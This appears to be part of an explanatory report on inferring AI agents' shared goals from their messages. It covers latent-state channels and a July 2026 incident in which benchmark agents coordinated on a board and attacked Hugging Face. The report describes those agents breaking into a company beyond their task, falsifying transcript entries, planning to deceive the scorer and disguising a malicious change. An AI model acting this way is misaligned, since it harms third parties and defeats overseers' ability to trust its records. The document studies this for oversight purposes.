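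$$P(g \mid z, a) \propto P(g)\sum_c P(c)\,P(z, a \mid g, c)$$

When the observer knows nothing about the dictionary, a new code word is equally probable under every goal, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and only the agents' actions change the observer's posterior.

A message can add something if the observer learned its meaning on earlier tasks. Suppose that earlier logs show that an agent writes "K7" with probability 0.9 when it is about to edit a test file and 0.05 otherwise, whatever its goal. Agents repairing the fault (R) plan such an edit with probability 0.1, and agents that only want the tests to pass (T) plan it with probability 0.6. On a new task, before anyone has acted,

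$$P(\text{K7} \mid R) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.135$$
$$P(\text{K7} \mid T) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.56$$

and the message lowers the probability of R from 0.7 to 0.36. If the edit then follows, R falls to 0.28, exactly where the edit alone would have put it. An observer who treated the two as independent would arrive at 0.09. The decoded message is valuable because it comes before the edit, and once the edit has happened it adds nothing.

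Another circularity may remain even with earlier logs. Cope and McBurney's observer doesn't know which square is the goal, but does know that the team wants to reach a square quickly. In the repository, the observer is trying to find out what kind of goal the group has. An observer who assumes that the agents are repairing the fault may translate "K7" as "the test is wrong", while one who assumes they are not may translate it as "make the test pass". Each translation fits the edits and appears to support the assumption behind it. To avoid this circularity, the observer needs tasks where the group's goal is known from other evidence, such as instructions the observer wrote.

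### Agents that exchange internal states

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers. The output of each layer is called a *hidden state*. The model also keeps a *KV cache*, stored numbers called keys and values that let it refer back to earlier text without processing it again. Normally, the model uses its last hidden state to choose a word, and another agent reads the words. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 pass these internal numbers between agents instead of words.

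*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that pauses one model partway through its layers, combines its activations with those of another model, and lets it continue. The paper reports improvements of up to 27% over communication in English, with less than a quarter of the computation.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LatentMAS. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each of the first three feeds its last hidden state back into itself as the next input for a few dozen steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) than agents communicating in text, and ran about four times as fast.

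LatentMAS agents are copies of one model, so their caches are compatible, but different models need a translator. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small translator that converts one model's cache for use by another. In early experiments, it was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text.

An observer is still unlikely to encounter such channels outside research. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) and *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) state that deployed systems communicate only in natural language.

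### How much can an observer read?

In LatentMAS, the cache includes the question and the sender's instructions, which the observer can usually find as text. It is harder to read what the sender added in the steps that produced no words.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (*LatentLens*, 2026) tested how much of the subject matter survives in those steps. They ran LatentMAS on difficult science questions and trained simple classifiers to tell from the hidden states whether a question was about physics, chemistry or biology, and which narrower field it came from. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on hidden states from agents that were writing text. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over three agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each score gives every subject equal weight.

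| What the classifier saw | Broad subject | Narrower field |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 22 | 6 |
| First state, agents writing text | 83 | 35 |
| First state, LatentMAS | 74 | 35 |
| First 20 states, agents writing text | 84 | 42 |
| First 20 states, LatentMAS | 52 | 17 |

With a classifier like this, an observer could often tell that the agents were working on chemistry, but rarely which kind. The group's goal is usually an even finer detail, since R and T both concern the same failing test. But these figures are a lower limit on what the states contain, because a more powerful method might find more.

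Other researchers have built such readers for single models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions in English about another model's internal states. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, in which one model writes a description of a state and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description. The error in the rebuilt state measures how much the description preserved, but a description with a low error can still contain false sentences. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that an oracle's answers need a confidence estimate. It covers methods that describe one hidden state at a time, whereas a LatentMAS agent passes on keys and values from every layer and position.

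According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of one model can share caches directly. An observer with a copy of the agents' model could therefore load an intercepted cache into it and ask what the agents are trying to do. The answer would need checking, because the copy would be generating new text rather than transcribing the message.

### What traffic reveals without its content

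Even if the observer can't read the messages, a log may record who contacted whom, when, and how much they sent. If every message in the repository comes from one agent, that agent may be directing the others. If an agent edits a test file within seconds of receiving a message, the message may have caused the edit. But timing alone can mislead, because both agents may have reacted to the same failing test.

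The amount of data agents exchange is a poor measure of its importance. Yang and colleagues gave the last agent in LatentMAS the other agents' instructions but no messages, and it answered an average of 81.6% of questions correctly across seven tests. Adding the other agents' internal states lowered this to 64.2%. Replacing those states with zeros raised it to 82.6%, so the agents had been exchanging a lot of data that made the answers worse. Most of the damage came from a faulty conversion step, but the states also lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 72.9% with a smaller model for which the conversion worked properly. These results conflict with the gains that Zou and colleagues report. Yang and colleagues suggest that the improvement seen in comparisons with a single agent came from the extra instructions rather than the channel.

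To find out whether a channel matters, Lowe and colleagues recommend training the agents again without it, or changing the messages and measuring the effect. They warn against just cutting the channel after training, because a neural network may fail when it receives an unfamiliar input, such as a row of zeros, even if the messages it used to receive were meaningless.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied the second approach to LatentMAS. They gave the receiver the sender's real message, no message, or a message of similar length the sender had produced for a different question. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The effect of the real message is the sum of the other two columns, apart from rounding.

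| Model and test | Real message instead of none | Part that remains with another question's message | Part due to this question's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition maths | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

In the last row, a message about the wrong question produced most of the benefit. But an observer who only cut the channel would have seen accuracy fall by 10 points and might have concluded that the agents were sharing their work. In the first row, cutting the channel would have changed almost nothing, because the harm from receiving any message offset the benefit of its content. Each test used between 40 and 100 questions, so the figures are rough, and the last +1.9 could easily be chance.

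Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver had produced from the same question. On school maths, Qwen3-4B did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so the useful content didn't have to come from a teammate.

An observer who can rerun the repository task could swap messages in the same way. In an invented example, the second agent edits the test file in 12 of 20 runs after an unreadable message from the first, but in only 2 of 20 when the observer substitutes a message from another task. The first agent's messages are then a cause of the edits, which makes it more likely that the two agents share a goal and that the edits are evidence about both. They may still not share a goal, since the first agent may have sent only a neutral fact, such as the name of the failing test, which the second used for its own purposes.

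If swapping the messages changes nothing, the agents may still share a goal. Lowe and colleagues point out that agents can coordinate through a learned convention instead of communicating. The agents may also have a channel that the observer hasn't found.

### Does opacity suggest a bad goal?

A group may use an opaque channel to hide something or to save time and computation. As with private channels, the strength of the evidence depends on how often each kind of group would use one. Suppose that 40% of groups with goal R use an opaque channel because it is faster, and that 50% of groups with goal T use one, either for speed or to hide something. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.25 in favour of T, and the probability of R falls from 0.7 to 0.65.

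In LatentMAS the ratio is 1, because the developers chose the channel. Opacity is stronger evidence when the agents chose it despite having a working readable channel. If 2% of groups with goal R and 20% of groups with goal T would ignore an instruction to write in plain English, the ratio for a group that ignores it is 10. The probability of R then falls to 0.19. Even then, the observer should check whether the message was too long for the readable channel, or whether the agents copied the format from a file they were given.

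Unreadable messages can also harm a group with a good goal, because an observer cannot use them as evidence in the group's favour. In the repository, the readable message "we are repairing the fault" raised the probability of R to 0.76 after the edit, but the same sentence sent as a cache would leave it at 0.28.

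## Investigations of deployed agents that exchanged messages

After an incident, investigators have to work out what the agents were trying to do from the records that survive, whereas experimenters know what instructions they gave their agents. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was internally testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. About 700 of those agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to contact one another or to attack a real company.

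*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had over 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning trace, so the researchers could compare what agents told others, what they wrote for themselves and what they did.

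In an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the specified way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some noticed that they all used the same service for installing software and began leaving messages for one another there. The main message board started on the evening of July 8, when one agent asked for ideas about an impossible task. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it.

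### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Hugging Face, the company under attack, had evidence only of the intruder's actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and could describe what the intruder had reached, but it didn't know which model was involved. It also didn't suggest a motive, which was reasonable because a thief, a spy and an agent trying to pass a test could all have copied the same files.

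OpenAI also knew what task it had given the agents. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions, and described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Hugging Face reached a similar view in a later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company called the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat by an agent that had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions. The evidence was about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face had recovered, according to the same timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company softened its wording about answer keys on July 30 and wrote only of apparent connections.

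Wijk and colleagues think instead that the agents attacked mainly to learn the workings of the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. The break-in itself is weak evidence for this, because agents looking for solutions would search the same databases as agents looking for the scorer's code, so the likelihood ratio of those searches is close to 1. The researchers based their conclusion on what the agents knew and believed before the attack.

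Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they had little reason to steal flags three days later. But they were afraid to submit the flags they produced, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

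An observer who knew the real scoring rules but not the agents' mistake would have struggled to explain the attack. The messages and reasoning traces were valuable mainly because they revealed that mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to the goal of stealing answers and 0.2 to the goal of studying the scorer, then learns that the agents already had the flags. Agents that only wanted answers would probably not attack a company to get them again, so the observer might put the probability of an attack at 0.05. For agents that feared the scorer, it might be 0.4. The probability that the agents were studying the scorer rises to 0.67.

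Besides flags, records of another model's attempts could be useful, because they might show an agent how to pass in a way that the scorer would accept. On July 9, the agent that had started the board wanted to see a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test. To find out what most agents wanted, an AI model read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tagged every reason it found in them.

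| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of these agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so the tags don't show which mattered more. The model also picked a main reason for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues warn that they had no time to check the classifications carefully and that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart.

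Even so, only large errors in one direction would change which group is larger. If the model misjudged only agents that really wanted solutions or records, it would have had to misclassify a third of them for the two groups to be equal, at 45 each. But the figures describe agents that joined at the peak, and the few that first found a way in may have had other reasons.

The agents' behavior after the break-in adds a little support. One coordinator asked other agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in their tests. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, and a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, probably because something outside the group shut them down. So the drop in activity is weak evidence that the agents had been disappointed.

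In all these explanations, the agents wanted to pass the test. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 still describes them as pursuing the goal of solving their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, calls their actions misaligned with the goals of those tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, while the tasks were meant to measure skill.

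The disagreement about the step in between matters for preventing such attacks. If the agents had attacked only to get answers, OpenAI could have removed the motive by keeping answers off Hugging Face. But agents that already had their flags and wanted to understand the scorer would still have had that reason to attack.

### What the board could have revealed in advance

In the maze experiment, an instruction helped observers most before anyone had moved. Messages on the board could likewise have helped OpenAI before the agents acted. By the morning of July 9, an agent was asking the others about login details for Hugging Face. Another agent posted working login details a day later. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11, nearly two days after the request. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19.

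Someone would have had to read the request and take it seriously. According to OpenAI, agents had been using improvised boards since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the people in charge of incident response still did not clearly understand the significance of the messages.

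The July 9 request was harder to find at the time than it seems in hindsight. Agents posted 1,188 messages in the board's first three hours, many of them about ways to cheat on a test. An observer might reasonably have inferred that the agents planned to cheat without expecting them to attack another company.

### Was there one group goal?

The actions gave little sign of how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as a single autonomous agent. In its first report, Hugging Face wrote that it had separated genuine impact from decoy activity, which implies a plan to distract the defenders. The board shows that hundreds of agents were trying overlapping approaches, often with only a vague hope of finding something useful. To a defender who assumed one intruder, the attempts that led nowhere could have looked like decoys.

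OpenAI had told each agent to pass its own task. A general way to fool the scorer would help all of them, so they could have worked together while each cared only about its own result. To tell a shared goal from individual goals that happen to coincide, an observer needs cases where helping the group would harm the agent that helps.

Wijk and colleagues found that several of the board's projects depended on experiments that could crash an agent's run or make it fail its task. Some of the results would reach the board only after the agent had stopped running, so it could not benefit from them. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early for an experiment. It agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero.

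That reasoning weakens the evidence, because a sacrifice distinguishes a committed member from a selfish one only if the agent has something to lose, and these agents often believed they had nothing to lose. Many had seen their flag in a way they thought would disqualify them, and recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew minutes before submitting its own task, because it judged the risk to itself too great for the small amount the others would learn.

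Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. A teammate pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's trace mentions fairness and ends with a decision to keep the promise, although the researchers could not confirm that it did. This is close to what Gilbert calls a joint commitment. The promise also had an observable effect, because the agent treated it as a reason to act against its inclination.

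The board had leaders, but no single agent directed it. The most active early coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those posted while it was running. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work derived from its assignments, though the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The coordinator's share of assignments also fell from roughly 20% on July 9 to 5% on July 11, and other agents led the attack. An obedient agent may carry out an assignment whatever its own goal, so the assignments are better evidence of who influenced whom than of what each agent wanted.

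The agents also had rules for working together, such as rules for announcing a hold on shared files or vetoing another agent's plan. In one case, an agent took over a file whose owner had stopped responding, after announcing a countdown so that others could object. In another, an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. One agent accused an unknown peer of being reckless or malign after something it had reserved was changed.

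About 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it trained the research model while the earlier boards existed. One of its researchers also told the investigators that agents had received some training in collaboration. If the agents already tended to join any group they found, their joining is weaker evidence about this group's goal.

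The refusals are informative because they were so rare. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Roughly 500 board users never took part, but most of them were probably absent rather than unwilling. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines.

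A third agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the agent that proposed it obeyed. Both were using a computer that the group had broken into, so the group evidently had limits on its methods that an observer could not have inferred from the attack alone. Those limits rarely had much effect. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

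A shared goal fits this evidence better than coincidence does, at least for the agents that took risks on the board's behalf. Beating the scorer explains most of the group's work. Attacking Hugging Face was a means to that goal. Agents took part in the attack for several reasons, and some might have joined any large project under way.

### What the agents hid, and from whom

The agents openly discussed cheating on the board. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for attempts to mislead people and found only rare and weak signs that agents were thinking about human readers. If the agents didn't expect engineers to read the board, they had no reason to mask the group's goal there, so their messages were unusually good evidence of it.

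The agents were less frank where Hugging Face's staff might look. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. An observer would have had to read the board to see what the agents were working on, because that description declared a false goal. The board wasn't complete either. One agent considered keeping a discovery to itself for a while, because the company might close the gap if other agents rushed to it.

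The agents worried far more about automated checks than about people. They often reasoned about how to get past security filters, and at least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts to deceive the scorer. Earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%. None tried to alert a person to what was happening, and only three to six considered it. Some of these decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

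Although some agents wanted to alter the record of their actions, a separate search found no evidence that agents planned to write misleading reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the agents may have been unconcerned about their reasoning traces because OpenAI tries not to train on them. In this incident, an observer therefore had more reason to suspect the logged actions than the private reasoning.

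### When logged actions are false

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. An entry might show a command that never ran, or output that the command hadn't produced. Every case the researchers found was a small, obvious test, and they saw no agent falsify entries to hide a larger action. Their search missed at least one falsified transcript that they found by other means, so the true share is probably higher. Thorough enough falsification might be undetectable, but the researchers would then have expected to find some cases between that and the obvious tests.

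A small chance of falsification can greatly weaken an action that would otherwise be convincing. Suppose that, after the edit in the repository, the log shows an agent restoring the original test file. A group that is repairing the fault (R) does this with a probability of 0.5, and a group that only wants the tests to pass (T) does it with a probability of 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 25, and the probability of R rises from 0.28 to 0.91. Now suppose that a group with goal T has a 7% chance of being one that fakes the entry as often as an honest group would produce it. The ratio becomes

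$$\frac{0.5}{0.93 \times 0.02 + 0.07 \times 0.5} \approx 9.3$$

and R rises only to 0.78. For a typical entry in the July transcripts, 7% would be much too high, because the falsified transcripts contained few false entries among a great many true ones. For the one entry that an agent most needs its reader to believe, it could be too low.

Incomplete records can also mislead. The agents' computers sometimes reset and erased recent activity, which removed about 3–4% of what the agents did after they found the board. One agent found messages it had written before a reset and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

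Comparing records that different systems keep can reduce these risks. The researchers searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted 100 random messages from the board. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely sender for six more. Agents seem to have failed to delete or edit messages on the board during the attack. But other agents had gained administrator access to the service by July 19, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20, so the researchers could not rule out later changes. A copy that the agents couldn't reach would have shown whether any messages had been changed.

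### Terse messages and uncertain senders

The agents wrote in strings of abbreviations joined by underscores. The first message on the main board ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which meant that the program threw away the only data the agent could affect and that the agent wanted suggestions. Other agents often understood such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest they did so because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Such agents can have a lot in common before they exchange any messages, and an outside reader has no record of them agreeing on it.

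The researchers saw the term "PHASEONE" all over the board and mistook it for a stage in a large project. On their third visit, they learned that it was usually the name of an agent. They could correct the mistake because OpenAI had by then given them nearly all the relevant transcripts, which showed who had written each message and what its readers did next. Earlier, they had only about 285 transcripts, covering about 30% of the activity, and could not tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

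Much of the traffic wasn't readable as text. The researchers identified at least 5,855 shared files and probably missed a few hundred more. They decoded 4,489 (77%) of the identified files but ran or inspected far fewer. Most of the files they didn't decode were incomplete or damaged. Agents also communicated outside the main board, although OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same service.

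Few of the messages stated plans directly. The researchers could classify about 75,000 items from July 7 to 13, of which roughly 37,400 shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked for something, and 3,800, or 5%, were coordination messages such as assignments and holds. The goal was evident mainly from what the agents asked about, so an observer who searched for announcements of a goal would have missed most of the evidence.

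Names on the board were unreliable, since any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent confessed that it had confused two names, accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an unwanted response. Others worried about deliberate impersonation. Some agents then began signing their messages with a cryptographic key, which let readers check that two messages came from the same source. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, a tiny part of the total. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

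An observer who is wrong about who sent a message can misjudge whether agents agree. One agent posting under two names looks like two agents agreeing, while an honest difference of opinion between two agents who share a name can look like a broken promise. The researchers were unsure at first whether each name belonged to one agent, and became more confident when they could trace almost any message to a transcript. Signatures alone wouldn't have been enough, because a key shows that the sender is the same as before but doesn't identify the agent.

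### An analyst that takes the agents' side

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, because three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days. The model's work cost about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes, some of which the researchers didn't notice for a while. It once missed a large amount of data, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

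More systematically, the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summary of the malicious change that an agent had labelled as diagnostics didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. The agent had obtained approval from the board, but this approval came from other agents in the same attack. When the researchers asked a second instance to review the case, it cited the approval as a reason the first summary might have overstated the concern.

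This bias could easily make agents look more honest or better organised than they were, so the finding that they seldom tried to deceive people deserves extra caution. The finding about the scorer is less affected, because it is also supported by the fact that agents already had flags they were not submitting. A sympathetic reader could still exaggerate how clearly each agent had thought about its reasons.

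GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. A different model would be less likely to share the agents' habits, though it might understand their shorthand less well. Hugging Face used another model, GLM-5.2, on its own records because the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack data.

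An observer can measure this kind of bias by giving the analyst a mix of honest transcripts and transcripts from agents instructed to deceive, then counting how often the analyst excuses the deception. If the analyst reports deception in half of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones, a report has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of deception, but the absence of a report has a ratio of only 1.9 in favour of honesty.

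### Moltbook and goals without actions

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, presents nearly the opposite problem. Anyone could read what its users declared, but few posts led to actions that a reader could check. People also disputed how many posts came from agents acting on their own rather than from humans who had written or prompted them.

Uncertainty about authorship alone can remove most of a message's value. As an invented example, suppose that a post proposes a private language for agents. A group that really intends to hide its communication produces such a post with a probability of 0.5, and a group that doesn't with a probability of 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Now suppose that 40% of posts come from people playing the part of agents, who would write this with a probability of 0.3 whatever the real agents want. The ratio falls to

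$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.42}{0.15} = 2.8$$

An agent that did write the post might have been following its owner's instructions or repeating a familiar story about machines that plot in secret. A reader could begin to separate these explanations by checking whether any agents later used the language. On the July board, the researchers could trace a request for help to the agent that made it, read that agent's private reasoning and see how others responded. Without such records, a goal declared on a public forum is mostly evidence of what its authors tend to write.
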